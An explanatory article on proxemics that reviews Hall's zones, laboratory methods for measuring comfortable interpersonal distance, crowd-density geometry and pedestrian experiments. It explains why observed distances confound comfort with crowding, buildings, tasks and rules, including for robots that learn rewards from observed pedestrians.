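# Interpersonal distance as evidence of comfort: how crowding, buildings, tasks and rules confound it

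## What can the distance between two people tell us?

Two strangers on a full commuter train may stand with their shoulders touching because there is nowhere else to stand. On an empty platform, the same two people will usually stand several metres apart, even if their feelings about each other have not changed.

The distance between two people is easy to record, and it sometimes reflects the distance they prefer. Two people who stand shoulder to shoulder on an empty platform, for example, almost certainly know each other. But people also move closer together or further apart because of how full a place is, the shape of the building, what they are doing there and what rules they have to follow. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), gave the study of how people use space its name, proxemics. Engineers are now interested in it too, because someone has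 to decide how far a robot should stay from the people it shares a corridor with.

### Measured distance, personal space and comfort

*Interpersonal distance* is the measured physical separation between two people. The measurement doesn't depend on what either person wants, and two observers with a tape measure will get the same answer if they agree where to measure from. The choice of points matters because two adults whose centres are half a metre apart have very little space between their shoulders.

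*Personal space* is the area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort. The psychologist Robert Sommer, an early researcher on the subject, described it as an invisible boundary around the body that intruders must not cross. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) point out in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that researchers can locate this boundary only after the fact, from how a person reacts when somebody crosses it. The person may step back, turn a shoulder or look at the floor.

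Crowding makes discomfort harder to detect from distance. A passenger on a full train cannot step back, so the most visible reaction to intrusion disappears where intrusion is most common. Hall described American subway riders as keeping as still as possible, pulling away from any touch if they can, tensing their muscles if they can't, and fixing their eyes on nothing in particular. An overhead camera that logs positions would miss nearly all of this and record two people standing quietly at close range.

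*Comfort distance* is the distance a person would choose, or rate as comfortable, when free to choose. Passengers on a full train don't have that freedom. Researchers estimate comfort distance by letting people pick a distance or asking them to judge one.

Published definitions often skip that condition. A review of brain research, *Neural Alterations in Interpersonal Distance (IPD) Cognition* (2021), defines interpersonal distance as a physical distance that people "choose to maintain". Under that definition every measured gap is a chosen one, so there is no way to ask whether people were constrained. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation* (2021) gives a typical average of 60 to 100 centimetres for "personal space or interpersonal distance", as if the two were the same quantity. Treating them as the same probably does little harm in a laboratory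 where a volunteer can stop wherever she likes, since the measured distance should be close to the comfortable one, but on the train the two differ.

Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody has a stable personal space. People let friends closer than strangers, and their children closer than their friends. They want more room from the same person at work than at a party, and more when that person is in a bad mood. There is no clear reason to call any one of these distances the real personal space. The argument is compatible with steady differences between individuals, since some people are plainly more standoffish than others. But a comfort distance seems to belong to a particular pair of people in a particular situation, so anyone trying to learn a person's comfort distance from observation would need to find a whole set of distances.

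People also react to more than distance. Patterson and colleagues imagine an airport lounge where one stranger sits two seats from a traveller in the same row, and another sits six feet away, directly opposite and facing the traveller. The second stranger is harder to ignore despite being further away.

### Hall's four zones

The best-known figures in proxemics are Hall's. They began with an informal trial in which Hall talked to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still, and both noted where the voice shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later decided were too many. He settled on four zones, each with a close and a far phase.

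| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | What people do there, according to Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Touching, or nearly | 6–18 inches (15–46 cm) | Embrace, comfort, wrestle, whisper |
| Personal | 1.5–2.5 feet (46–76 cm) | 2.5–4 feet (76 cm–1.2 m) | Stand with a partner; discuss personal matters |
| Social | 4–7 feet (1.2–2.1 m) | 7–12 feet (2.1–3.7 m) | Work together, mix at a casual gathering, do formal business |
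| Public | 12–25 feet (3.7–7.6 m) | 25 feet (7.6 m) or more | Address an audience; keep back from an important figure |

The boundaries between the zones fall where the senses or the limbs reach a limit. The intimate zone ends where one person can no longer feel the warmth of the other's body. At the outer edge of the personal zone, two people can just touch fingers if both stretch out their arms. At twelve feet, an alert person has time to dodge an attack.

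Hall did not mean these figures as strict limits. He based them on observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business and the professions. He called the descriptions "only a first approximation" and warned that they did not represent Americans in general, let alone people in general. Noise or dim light would ordinarily bring people closer together. The distance two people used also depended on their relationship, how they felt about each other at the time and what they were doing.

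The zones also call for caution because they may not be about comfort at all. Patterson and colleagues describe them as spaces in which interaction happens, rather than spaces that surround an individual. Hall's own language is looser, and in *The Hidden Dimension* he writes of "a series of invisible bubbles" around a person. But the way he drew the boundaries mostly supports Patterson's reading. The boundary at four feet, for example, is roughly where one person can no longer easily lay hands on another. The zones do not show whether anybody minds a colleague standing three feet away.

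Furniture sets the distance even in one of Hall's examples of the far social phase. In an office with a standard desk, the visitor sits eight or nine feet from the person on the other side because that is where the chair is.

### Density and crowding

*Crowd density* is the number of people per square metre. *Crowding* is the unpleasant feeling of having too little space. Everyday English uses "crowded" for both, as did much early research. The psychologist Daniel Stokols objected to this in *On the distinction between density and crowding* (1972), arguing that density is necessary for crowding but usually not enough to produce it. People in a small, full room may not feel short of space if they are on friendly terms, have lived or worked in tight quarters before, or are doing things that don't get in each other's way. The same room feels smaller when people are competing or have to coordinate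 their movements. Stokols made an exception for extreme shortages of space, where density alone is enough to cause crowding.

Stokols (1976), in *The Experience of Crowding in Primary and Secondary Environments*, treats crowding as a form of stress that occurs when a person's demand for space exceeds the supply. Demand can vary even when the supply stays the same. At a packed concert, the lack of room is a minor problem because listeners only lose the freedom to move about. Next to somebody who seems likely to turn violent, the same lack of room is a threat.

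A concertgoer and a train passenger can be equally close to their neighbours, in equally dense crowds, and feel quite differently about it. Short distances in a dense crowd therefore do not show that people like being close, or that everyone there is miserable.

### One number, several causes

Suppose a camera records two people standing 40 centimetres apart. They might be a couple, strangers on a full train, friends leaning in to hear each other over loud music, or tourists looking at the same map. The distance is the same in each case, so we can't tell from it alone why they are standing so close. This problem, in which one measurement has several possible causes, is called *confounding*. Hall thought people misunderstand the human sense of space partly because they expect every effect to have a single identifiable cause.

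A *situational constraint* is anything other than liking or disliking closeness that limits or shifts the distances people keep. Four kinds matter most here:

- Density: when many people share a small floor, there is no room for each of them to keep a wide gap.
- Buildings: walls, doorways and fixed seats limit where a person can stand or sit.
- Tasks: two people who carry a table together stand about as far apart as the table is long.
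- Rules: during the COVID-19 pandemic, distancing rules kept apart people who might otherwise have stood close.

Density tends to produce *compressed spacing*, meaning distances shorter than people would choose, because there is no room for more. But a distancing rule or a wide desk can keep people further apart than they would like.

The distance a person keeps is easier to interpret if we know what else they could have done. Their *choice set* consists of the options that were open to them when they acted. On an empty platform, it includes almost any gap up to the length of the platform, but in a full carriage it may contain one patch of floor. A passenger who squeezes onto that patch could have waited for the next train, so their choice shows that they preferred getting home sooner to having more space, but it is poor evidence of the distance they like.

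Collecting more of the same data does not help much, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not an error that every observation shares. A thousand passengers in the same rush hour are all short of room for the same reason, so their average distance is a very precise estimate of rush-hour spacing but still a poor measure of how close they are comfortable standing.

People also do not move to a comfortable distance as soon as a constraint is removed. The sociologist Stefan Hirschauer studied this in lifts, where the walls limit every position and only the first rider can choose freely where to stand. In *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005), he describes how riders move apart when a lift empties, but only after a slight delay and not to the greatest possible distance, because a quick retreat would look like a rejection of the person next to them. The essay relies on close observation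 and self-observation, without counts, so it is hard to say how general the pattern is. Still, it suggests that two people in a half-empty lift may be standing closer than either would like, out of politeness. The empty platform is a better test, although a bench, a patch of shade or the spot where the train doors will open can draw strangers together there as well.

### Why robot builders want comfort distances

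A *reward function* is a formula that scores how good each outcome is for a person or a machine. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn high scores. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour, assumes that it roughly maximises some reward function, and infers what that function might be. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and some early methods for solving it. The answer is seldom unique, because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

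Reward functions are appealing partly because a machine can use them in new settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites self-driving vehicles, for which engineers have inferred reward functions from expert demonstrations and then used them in unfamiliar driving environments. The hope is that this will also work for robots that move among pedestrians.

Such robots need some account of comfort as well as efficiency. According to *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), robots that learn to navigate by reinforcement learning can reach their goals reliably and still violate people's personal space or move abruptly. To address this, some designers write distance zones like Hall's into a costmap, a map that marks how undesirable it is for the robot to be at each spot. Others put a distance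 into the reward function. In *KinematicRL* (2026), which uses distance as a practical stand-in for human comfort, the robot earns a bonus for reaching its goal and loses points for collisions, for time taken, and for coming closer to anyone than a set minimum comfort distance.

A designer can get that minimum from a *comfort model*, a function that predicts how comfortable people are at a given distance in a given situation. One way to build the model is to write it by hand from published figures. Hall's figures, however, describe the distances middle-class Americans kept from each other in the 1960s, and the robot needs the distance people want from a machine. The other way is to learn the model from recordings of real pedestrians. If those recordings come from full trains, and the model doesn't represent how full the trains were, IRL can return a reward function that gives a high reward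 for being 30 centimetres from a stranger. A robot with that reward function could roll up to within touching distance of a lone passenger on an empty platform without incurring a penalty.

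## How is a comfortable distance measured?

To measure comfort distance, psychologists usually place a volunteer and a stranger a few metres apart in a quiet room and let the volunteer decide how much of the gap to close.

### The stop-distance method

The stop-distance method dates from around 1970. According to *The anisotropy of personal space* (Welsch, von Castell and Hecht, 2019), Robert Sommer's student Williams had an assistant walk up to people until they judged the distance most comfortable for conversation.

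In the passive form, the volunteer stands still and somebody else approaches. The version in *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation* starts with the volunteer and an assistant three metres apart. The assistant walks slowly forward with a neutral expression while both keep eye contact. The volunteer says "okay" when the assistant reaches the distance the volunteer would normally keep when talking to someone they have just met. The assistant then stops, and a colleague measures the gap between the tips of the two people's shoes. In the active form, the assistant stands still and the volunteer walks forward, stopping at that conversational distance. The researchers repeat each form several times and average the results.

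People tended to keep slightly more distance in the passive form, where the other person approaches, perhaps because they could see an intrusion coming but could prevent it only by speaking up early. Welsch and colleagues found no difference between the two forms, and any difference seems to be small. In *Association of Chronic Low Back Pain With Personal Space Regulation*, Weng, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared people who had back pain with healthy adults. The healthy group kept 61 centimetres from a stranger of their own gender when the stranger approached and 55 when they approached the stranger.

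The direction of approach also matters little. In *The shape of personal space* (Hecht, Welsch and colleagues, 2019), 66 people walked up to a partner from eight directions and stopped about a metre away whether they came from the front, the side or behind.

The answers are also fairly repeatable. When Welsch and colleagues ran the test twice in one session, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.85 for the passive form and 0.94 for the active form, where 1 would mean that the second round reproduced the differences between people perfectly. One person's answer could still shift by 10 to 15 centimetres. Agreement is weaker over longer periods. Hecht and colleagues cite a study of prisoners in which the correlation after ten weeks was 0.65. People therefore have a fairly steady answer to one question in one room, but these figures don't show that they would keep the same distance on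 a station platform.

### The graphic scale

Large surveys use a drawing because walking strangers up to thousands of volunteers would take a long time. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues printed two human figures, A and B, at opposite ends of a line marked from 0 to 220 centimetres. Respondents imagined being A and marked how close B could come while they still felt comfortable in a conversation. They did this three times, with B as a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The task needs few words, so it is easier to use in many languages.

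In all, 8,943 people aged 17 to 88 in 42 countries filled in the form. *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that the average distance for a stranger ranged from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, with England near one metre. People in warmer countries let strangers come closer but kept people they were close to further away.

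Sorokowska and colleagues report overall averages of 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close persons. After rounding, these match the intercepts of their statistical models, which are the values the models predict when every predictor equals zero. The figure for close persons can't be the average answer, because even Norway, which had the lowest national average for close persons, came out at about 40 centimetres. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, reused the data for 22 European countries and found that most national averages were below a metre.

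In *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System*, Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj (2021) report that 614 Croatians in the original survey put strangers at an average of 109 centimetres, acquaintances at 90 and close persons at 76. The figure for close persons is well outside Hall's intimate zone, but the survey asked about distance during conversation. A different Croatian sample put strangers at 142 centimetres in the spring of 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown.

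People fill in the form without standing near anyone, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may differ from real choices. They also did not specify whether B was a man or a woman, so some women may have imagined a strange man walking up to them. This may help explain why women in the survey wanted slightly more room from strangers than men did, whereas in Hecht's laboratory pairs of female students stood about 22 centimetres closer than pairs of men.

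### How discomfort changes with distance

A stop-distance test gives one distance per person. A comfort model also needs data on how much people mind when someone stands nearer or further away than that.

Welsch and colleagues measured comfortable distance with 24 students. They taped marks on the floor so that each student could face an assistant at 15 distances, from 40 to 250 centimetres. The students imagined that they were in an open space in an unfamiliar city, asking a stranger for directions. They wore a blindfold while one of the two moved to a new mark, then took it off and rated the distance on a scale from −100 (far too close) through 0 (ideal) to +100 (far too distant). In case they had been too polite to say aloud that the assistant was too close, they answered in one round with a joystick that she couldn't read, and the ratings were much the same.

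Each student's curve was roughly a lopsided V, with its lowest point at the distance that student liked best. Ignoring the sign of the rating, discomfort rose by about 1.35 points for every centimetre too near and by about 0.46 points for every centimetre too far:

- If the other person is too near: discomfort ≈ 1.35 × (ideal distance − actual distance)
- If the other person is too far: discomfort ≈ 0.46 × (actual distance − ideal distance)

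For someone whose ideal distance is 90 centimetres, discomfort is about 40 points at 60 centimetres but only about 14 at 120. The other person would have to stand nearly 180 centimetres away to cause as much discomfort as at 60.

Each student's curve is V-shaped, but the group curve has a flat bottom between about 85 and 100 centimetres, as if people did not care where in that range the other person stood. Welsch and colleagues attribute the flat part to averaging Vs whose lowest points are in different places. Students could still have a real tolerance of less than 15 centimetres, because the marks were 15 centimetres apart.

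The ratings also provide a check on the stop-distance method. The shortest distance that students rated as free of discomfort averaged 88 centimetres, and so did their stop distance. The two measures matched less closely for individual students, with a correlation of 0.55.

It is less certain whether people mind a stranger being too far away. In the *Rough Sketch* study, 19 people faced strangers at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times their own stop distance, and discomfort did not rise again at the long distances. But they were rating statements such as "I want to move away" and "This person is making me uncomfortable", which gave them no way to say that someone was too far away. Welsch's students had a reason to talk, and their scale had a "too far" side. As Welsch and colleagues note, being too far away is only uncomfortable for someone who wants to interact. A pedestrian who just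 wants to get past a stranger probably doesn't feel this discomfort.

The two studies also disagree about how discomfort rises when the other person is too close. Welsch's ratings fitted a straight line better than an exponential curve. The *Rough Sketch* ratings fitted a power law, in which discomfort rises faster and faster as the other person gets closer. Neither study settles this, because Welsch and colleagues did not report testing a power law and *Rough Sketch* used only five distances. The difference matters for crowds because the two shapes differ most at very short range.

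### Skin conductance

Ratings depend on what people are willing to say. Skin conductance is harder to control. It measures how easily electricity passes through the skin, and it rises with sweating. In *The physiological correlates of interpersonal space*, Candini, Battaglia and colleagues (2021) recorded it in 23 people while an unfamiliar woman stood at five distances from them, between 25 and 105 centimetres. The response grew as she got closer. At the shortest distances it was also stronger when she was approaching than when she was moving away, so people were reacting partly to what they expected her to do next.

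The same people then did a stop-distance test. Those whose skin response rose most steeply also tended to prefer more room, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in preferred distance. Skin conductance is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what distance they prefer. It also registers arousal of any kind, and a stranger's closeness can be arousing whether it is pleasant or not.

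Still, skin response gives some support to the distances people state. In the *Rough Sketch* study, it was raised at one quarter and one half of each person's stop distance and roughly level from the stop distance outwards. Discomfort ratings also flattened out at the stop distance.

### Why published averages disagree

Welsch and colleagues found published averages ranging from 35 centimetres to 120 or more. Part of the spread is because researchers measure between different points and ask participants for different things.

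| Study | What volunteers had to find | Measured between | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecht and colleagues | Most comfortable distance for asking directions | Body centres | about 100 cm |
| Welsch and colleagues | Comfortable distance for asking directions | Body centres | 88 cm |
| Weng and colleagues, healthy group | Normal distance from a stranger | Toes | 61 cm |
| Candini and colleagues | Most comfortable distance | Chests | about 51 cm |
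| Weng and colleagues, healthy group | Distance that feels uncomfortable | Toes | 32 cm |

The figures from Weng and colleagues are for a stranger of the same gender walking up to the volunteer.

Weng's 61 centimetres and the roughly 90 that Welsch and colleagues found may describe almost the same spacing. Measuring from the middle of each foot instead of the toes adds half a shoe length on each side, or 25 to 30 centimetres in total, which brings Weng's figure to about 90.

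The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. Weng's volunteers first stopped a stranger at a normal distance, then let the stranger continue until the volunteers felt uncomfortable, and the distance fell by almost half. Researchers use these phrases loosely. *Close encounters* (2025) defines comfort distance as the closest someone else can be while a person still feels comfortable, while Candini and colleagues asked for the distance that felt most comfortable. In *Association between loneliness and hippocampal responses to dynamic social stimuli*, volunteers stopped the assistant when they began to feel "slightly uncomfortable", and the researchers treated this as the normal distance for a conversation.

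Comfortable distance also varies widely from person to person. In *Don't stand so close to me*, individual averages ranged from 41 to 158 centimetres, with a mean of 80. Even with that much variation, the average of about 30 people has a standard error of only about five centimetres, so individual differences alone can't explain why one study finds an average of 35 centimetres and another 120. Differences in country and in who does the approaching probably explain some of the remaining gap.

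### How free is the choice?

Laboratory studies remove crowding, obstacles and minimum-distance rules, but the usual instructions still include a task. Someone who imagines asking for directions has to be close enough to hear the answer, so the result is a comfortable distance for conversation. That distance may be a poor guide to how much room the same person wants from a stranger in a queue.

The starting positions also limit which distances volunteers can choose. In Candini's test the woman began her approach from 105 centimetres, so a volunteer who preferred 150 centimetres could not choose it. The graphic scale stops at 220 centimetres, which is less of a problem because most national averages are under a metre.

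Politeness could also distort the results. In Hecht's experiment, the stationary partner privately rated the distance the other person had chosen, and the average rating did not differ reliably from "adequate". Hecht and colleagues concede that these partners may have been tolerant rather than satisfied.

One way round this is to hide what the experiment is about. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues did this in 2001 by asking people to walk up to a virtual figure and memorise the name on its shirt, while the computer logged how close they came. They came to about half a metre from the figure, roughly half the distance in Hecht's study. But Hecht and colleagues point out that people may have stepped closer than they liked in order to read the letters.

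For studying crowds, the greatest limitation is that the room is nearly empty. In their second experiment, which used virtual figures, Hecht and colleagues even told people to imagine asking for directions without other pedestrians crowding or distracting them. Welsch and colleagues suggest that in a packed marketplace the most comfortable distance would be shorter, but discomfort would rise just as steeply on either side of it. Their data cannot test this because every student faced one person at a time, but stop-distance tests among virtual crowds can.

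## How does crowd density limit the distance people can keep?

If a hundred people share a floor of a hundred square metres, they can't all stand two metres apart, even if they want to. This limit is geometric, so anyone can calculate it from the density without knowing how the people feel about each other.

### The most room everyone can have

Imagine a crowd on a very large floor, where everyone wants to be as far as possible from the person nearest to them. The best they can do is stand on a triangular grid, in which each person has six neighbours at the same distance. Philo and Philo (2022), in *2.15 or Not 2.15?*, work out the spacing by dividing the floor into diamonds, one for each person. A diamond consists of two equilateral triangles, so if neighbours are s metres apart, its area is about 0.866 × s² square metres. With p people per square metre, each person's share of the floor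 is 1/p square metres. Setting the two areas equal gives the ceiling, the greatest distance that everyone can keep at once:

- 0.866 × s² = 1/p, so s ≈ 1.075/√p

The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the density, so the density has to rise fourfold to halve the distance. One person can have more room than this only if someone else has less.

Real crowds don't form grids, so it helps to have a second benchmark, a crowd in which people stand at random spots and ignore each other. Dixon (2002) gives the standard results for random points:

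- Average distance to the nearest neighbour = 0.5/√p
- Chance that the nearest neighbour is within w metres = 1 − e^(−πpw²)

| People per square metre | Ceiling (triangular grid) | Average if placed at random | Share of randomly placed people with someone within 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.69 m | 1.25 m | 46% |
| 0.32 | 1.90 m | 0.88 m | 70% |
| 1 | 1.07 m | 0.50 m | 98% |
| 2 | 0.76 m | 0.35 m | over 99.9% |
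| 4 | 0.54 m | 0.25 m | over 99.9% |

The last column uses 1.1 metres as a round figure for the comfort distance between strangers, close to the distance Hecht's volunteers and the Croatian survey respondents chose for a conversation.

If people stand in a triangular grid, everyone can have 1.1 metres up to a density of about 0.95 people per square metre. Above that density, some people have to stand closer, whatever they prefer. In a randomly arranged crowd, the average distance to the nearest person falls below 1.1 metres at only about 0.2 people per square metre. Between those two densities, everyone can have 1.1 metres only if people spread out carefully. A short distance in that range is hard to interpret, because the two people may not mind being close or may have failed to coordinate with everyone around them.

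The random averages at the bottom of the table are unrealistic because they treat people as points. *The Fundamental Diagram of Pedestrian Movement Revisited* (Seyfried, Steffen and colleagues, 2005) cites an average body width of about 46 centimetres from earlier research. At four people per square metre, the ceiling is 54 centimetres, so two people side by side on the grid have about eight centimetres between their shoulders. They can stand closer front to back, since bodies are thinner in that direction.

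The maximum also assumes a floor without edges. People who stand against a wall need no room behind them, so in a small room everyone can keep more distance than the table gives. Four people in the corners of a room two metres square are two metres from their nearest neighbours at a density of one person per square metre, which is almost twice the figure in the table. Philo and Philo wrote their paper partly to correct geography textbooks that gave 2.15, the ratio of the grid distance to the random one, as the maximum for any area. That limit holds only for an unbounded area, and the ratio can be higher in a small space, especially a long, narrow one.

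### A crowd with known intentions

*Estimating density limits for walking pedestrians keeping a safe interpersonal distancing* (Echeverría-Huarte, Garcimartín and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told people what distance to keep, which is unknown in most recordings of crowds. In June 2020, at the University of Navarra in Spain, the researchers asked 38 volunteers to wander around a 76-square-metre arena, walled with tables, while staying either 1.5 or 2 metres apart. The arena held 12, 18, 24 or 32 people at a time, which gave densities of 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.42 people per square metre. The researchers tested the 2-metre instruction with up to 24 people and the 1.5-metre instruction with 18 or more.

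The volunteers started on crosses taped at the required distance, which also showed them how far it was, and began walking at a whistle. In the slow runs, the researchers asked them to walk as if window-shopping. In the fast runs, the volunteers decided how fast to walk, but the researchers reminded them that keeping their distance came first. Twice during each two-minute run, everyone had to go and touch one of the walls at a signal. A camera 12 metres overhead tracked their red hats 25 times a second, to within about 10 centimetres. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of density, speed and distance twice, and left the ten seconds after each wall signal out of the analysis.

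Twelve people in the arena could each keep up to 2.69 metres from their nearest neighbour, by the calculation for an unbounded floor, so they had plenty of room to stay two metres apart. Even so, the volunteers had a neighbour closer than two metres more than half of the time. With 24 people, almost everyone had a neighbour that close almost all of the time.

Dixon's formula predicts that people positioned at random, with no effort to keep apart, would have somebody within two metres about 87% of the time at the lower density (12 people) and 98% at the higher one (24 people). The figures would be slightly lower in an arena with walls. The instruction therefore probably made a difference with 12 people. With 24, it is hard to tell from the share of time below two metres whether the crowd was trying to obey. Volunteers still spent less time within a metre of somebody when they were aiming for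 two metres than when they were aiming for 1.5, so their effort did affect the closest approaches.

Walls also affect how far apart people can stand. The arena measured 11.4 by 6.7 metres, so the 24 volunteers could stand the required two metres apart in a grid of six people by four, which takes up only 10 by 6 metres. The formula for an unbounded floor would rule this out, because it gives a maximum spacing of 1.90 metres for 24 people in 76 square metres. But the volunteers could not walk around freely at that distance. The grid leaves only 1.4 metres to spare along the arena and 0.7 metres across it, and it keeps its spacing only if everyone moves in the same direction at the same speed. As soon as one person walks alone towards a neighbour, the gap between them falls below two metres.

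Echeverría-Huarte and colleagues conclude that walkers can stay one metre apart only if the density is no higher than 0.16 people per square metre, or about six square metres each. People standing still one metre apart on a triangular grid need only 0.87 square metres each, so walking freely takes roughly seven times as much floor space as standing in this grid. The multiple is approximate because 0.16 was the lowest density in the experiment and the next was 0.24, so the true limit could lie between them. It also depends on how many brief approaches one is willing to tolerate. Ordinary public places are well above this density. For example, Spanish rules normally allow 0.5 people per square metre in shopping malls.

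The volunteers also came closer together when they walked faster, except at the lowest density, perhaps because a fast walker covers more ground before reacting. In the slow runs, people sometimes stopped to let others pass, more often when they were aiming for two metres, but they never stopped in the fast runs.

Some volunteers may also have misjudged the distance. *Social distancing and the future of pedestrian dynamics* (2023), a review of this research, reports that people keep a set distance better in single file, where they only have to watch the person in front, than in an open space, where they must judge their distance from everyone around them. In one experiment it describes, the average distance grew during the session, which suggests that people get better at judging distance with practice.

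None of these explanations involves liking closeness. Someone who saw only the recorded positions, not the instructions, might conclude that people in Navarra were comfortable being a metre and a half from strangers during a pandemic.

### Distance and speed in single file

People walking in an open space can steer as well as change speed, so it is hard to tell why a gap is the size it is. Researchers often simplify the problem by having people walk in single file around a closed loop, with no overtaking.

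Seyfried and colleagues did this in Germany with a loop 17.3 metres long. On a closed loop, the average gap is just the length of the loop divided by the number of people. It was 1.15 metres with 15 people and 0.51 metres with 34, and nothing the walkers did could change it. They could only change their speed, which fell from 0.90 metres per second with 15 people to 0.17 with 34. A person alone on the loop walked at 1.24. Within this range, the gap and the speed fitted a straight line:

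- Gap in metres ≈ 0.36 + 1.06 × speed in metres per second

Part of the distance between two people in a moving queue is the room they need to take steps. When the queue has almost stopped, each person needs about 36 centimetres, measured from a point on one body to the same point on the next. This spacing grows by about 11 centimetres for every 0.1 metres per second of walking speed, because people take longer steps and leave more room in case the person in front slows down. At 0.7 metres per second, about half of normal walking speed, they need about 1.1 metres.

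Jelić, Appert-Rolland and colleagues (2011), in *Properties of pedestrians walking in line*, covered a wider range of densities with up to 28 people on circular paths in France. They found three patterns:

- With more than three metres in front of them, people walked at the speed they preferred.
- Between 1.1 and three metres, they slowed down only slightly.
- Below 1.1 metres, their speed fell steeply as the gap shrank.

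*Influence of individual factors on fundamental diagrams of pedestrians*, a 2021 single-file study, found that people start to walk freely at a gap of only about 1.5 metres. The disagreement with the French experiment is smaller than it looks, since people there barely slowed down as the gap shrank from three metres to 1.5. The change at 1.1 metres happens to match the round figure for comfort distance, but Jelić and colleagues measured speed and did not ask anyone about comfort.

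Jelić and colleagues also estimated how close people come when a line stops completely: 45 centimetres between body centres in France, against 37 in an earlier German experiment and 22 in an Indian one. They say this minimum can be seen as a minimal personal space. That is doubtful, because people in a jam are putting up with compressed spacing. The comparison between countries is also questionable, since the Indian estimate may mix data from the steep and shallow parts of the curve. Jelić and colleagues describe the cultural differences as weak.

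The relation between density and speed seems to hold outside single file as well. When Seyfried and colleagues converted their results to people per square metre, the results matched Ulrich Weidmann's summary of 25 earlier studies for densities between one and five. They divide Weidmann's curve into ranges. Below 0.7 people per square metre, pedestrians can overtake and mostly walk at their own speed. Between 0.7 and 2.3, they can hardly overtake, but in a one-way stream they can still avoid touching. Above 2.3, contact is hard to avoid.

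Even in a packed crowd, people can briefly make room for somebody. Kleinmeier, Köster and Drury (2020), in *Agent-based simulation of collective cooperation*, had 13 students wait in an area of 2.64 square metres while another person walked through them, which raised the density to 5.3 people per square metre. All 30 crossings succeeded, although the walkers slowed from 1.33 to 0.70 metres per second. The waiting students shifted by up to 25 centimetres on average and ended up about 14 centimetres from where they had started. They could still choose to give someone more space, but only by centimetres and for seconds at a time.

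### When nobody sets the density

In all the single-file experiments so far, the researchers set the density. If density were the only thing keeping people close, they would spread out when free to. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line without density constraint* (Appert-Rolland, Olivier and Pettré, 2023) tested this in a large sports hall in Rennes, with 36 adults on each of two days.

In one version, up to 36 people followed each other along a line about 20 metres long, behind a leader the researchers had told to walk slowly. Nobody could overtake, but anyone could hang back and leave as large a gap as they liked. The followers did not hang back, and their gaps and speeds matched those from Jelić's closed loop, where the researchers had fixed the density.

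In another version, 18 people had to form a moving circle of any size. Its radius averaged 3.8 metres, which gave each person about 1.3 metres of path. They settled on their spacing while forming the circle and mostly kept to it afterwards, although it varied from trial to trial.

Appert-Rolland and colleagues suggest that people in the line felt social pressure from behind, since anyone who left a large gap would hold up everyone following them, but they say they have no direct support for this. The short gaps could also be a habit from walking in queues, or people may simply not mind being close to someone's back. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because nobody asked the walkers how comfortable they were. But it does show that even when people are nominally free to choose their distance, the distance they choose may not be a reliable measure of comfort.

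### Friends walking side by side

Strangers usually want more room than a crowd allows. Friends who walk together want to be close, but even they move closer together at quite low crowd densities.

Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010), in *The walking behaviour of pedestrian social groups*, filmed pedestrians in Toulouse and identified groups by signs such as talking, laughing and gesturing. In a public square with 0.03 people per square metre, people walking in pairs were 78 centimetres apart on average. In a shopping street with 0.25 people per square metre, they were 54 centimetres apart. The two samples also differed in place, year and probably who was walking together, since the researchers filmed the square on a working afternoon and the street on a Saturday. Couples may be more common on a Saturday, and they may walk closer together at any density.

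Zanlungo, Brščić and Kanda (2015), in *Spatial-size scaling of pedestrian groups under growing density conditions*, avoided much of this problem by staying in one place. They tracked 3,305 pairs and 602 groups of three in a single corridor of a commercial building in Osaka, on working days and days off. As the density p rose, the average width of the groups fell in a roughly straight line:

- Width of a pair in metres ≈ 0.646 − 0.538 × p
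- Width of a group of three in metres ≈ 1.096 − 1.370 × p

A pair is about 65 centimetres wide in an empty corridor and about 48 centimetres wide at 0.3 people per square metre, near the top of the range studied. A group of three narrows from 110 centimetres to about 82 at 0.2 people per square metre.

Width measures only the sideways gap between two people, so it can shrink without them moving closer together. Part of the narrowing comes from pairs who walk one behind the other for a while, which brings their width close to zero. But the most common width also fell, so many pairs who stayed side by side must have moved closer.

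At 0.3 people per square metre, the most distance everyone can keep from each other is nearly two metres, so lack of space alone does not force friends to walk close together. But they also have to fit through the gaps between other people, and they need less room if they walk closer together or in single file, which lets strangers keep their distance.

A model can describe how groups narrow in a crowd without assuming that people's preferences change. Zanlungo and Kanda's *A mesoscopic model for the effect of density on pedestrian group dynamics* keeps the forces between group members the same and adds a sideways squeeze from the crowd that grows in proportion to density. Once fitted to pairs, the model correctly predicted the speed and size of groups of three. This doesn't prove that preferences stay the same in a crowd.

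The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure density. For their main results, Zanlungo and colleagues divided the floor into half-metre squares and averaged the number of people in each over five minutes. When they instead counted everyone in a rectangle of six by four metres around the group at that moment, pairs still narrowed as density rose, but the slope fell by more than half, from 0.538 to 0.234. A rule such as "friends lose five centimetres for every extra 0.1 people per square metre" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the area and time over which to count people.

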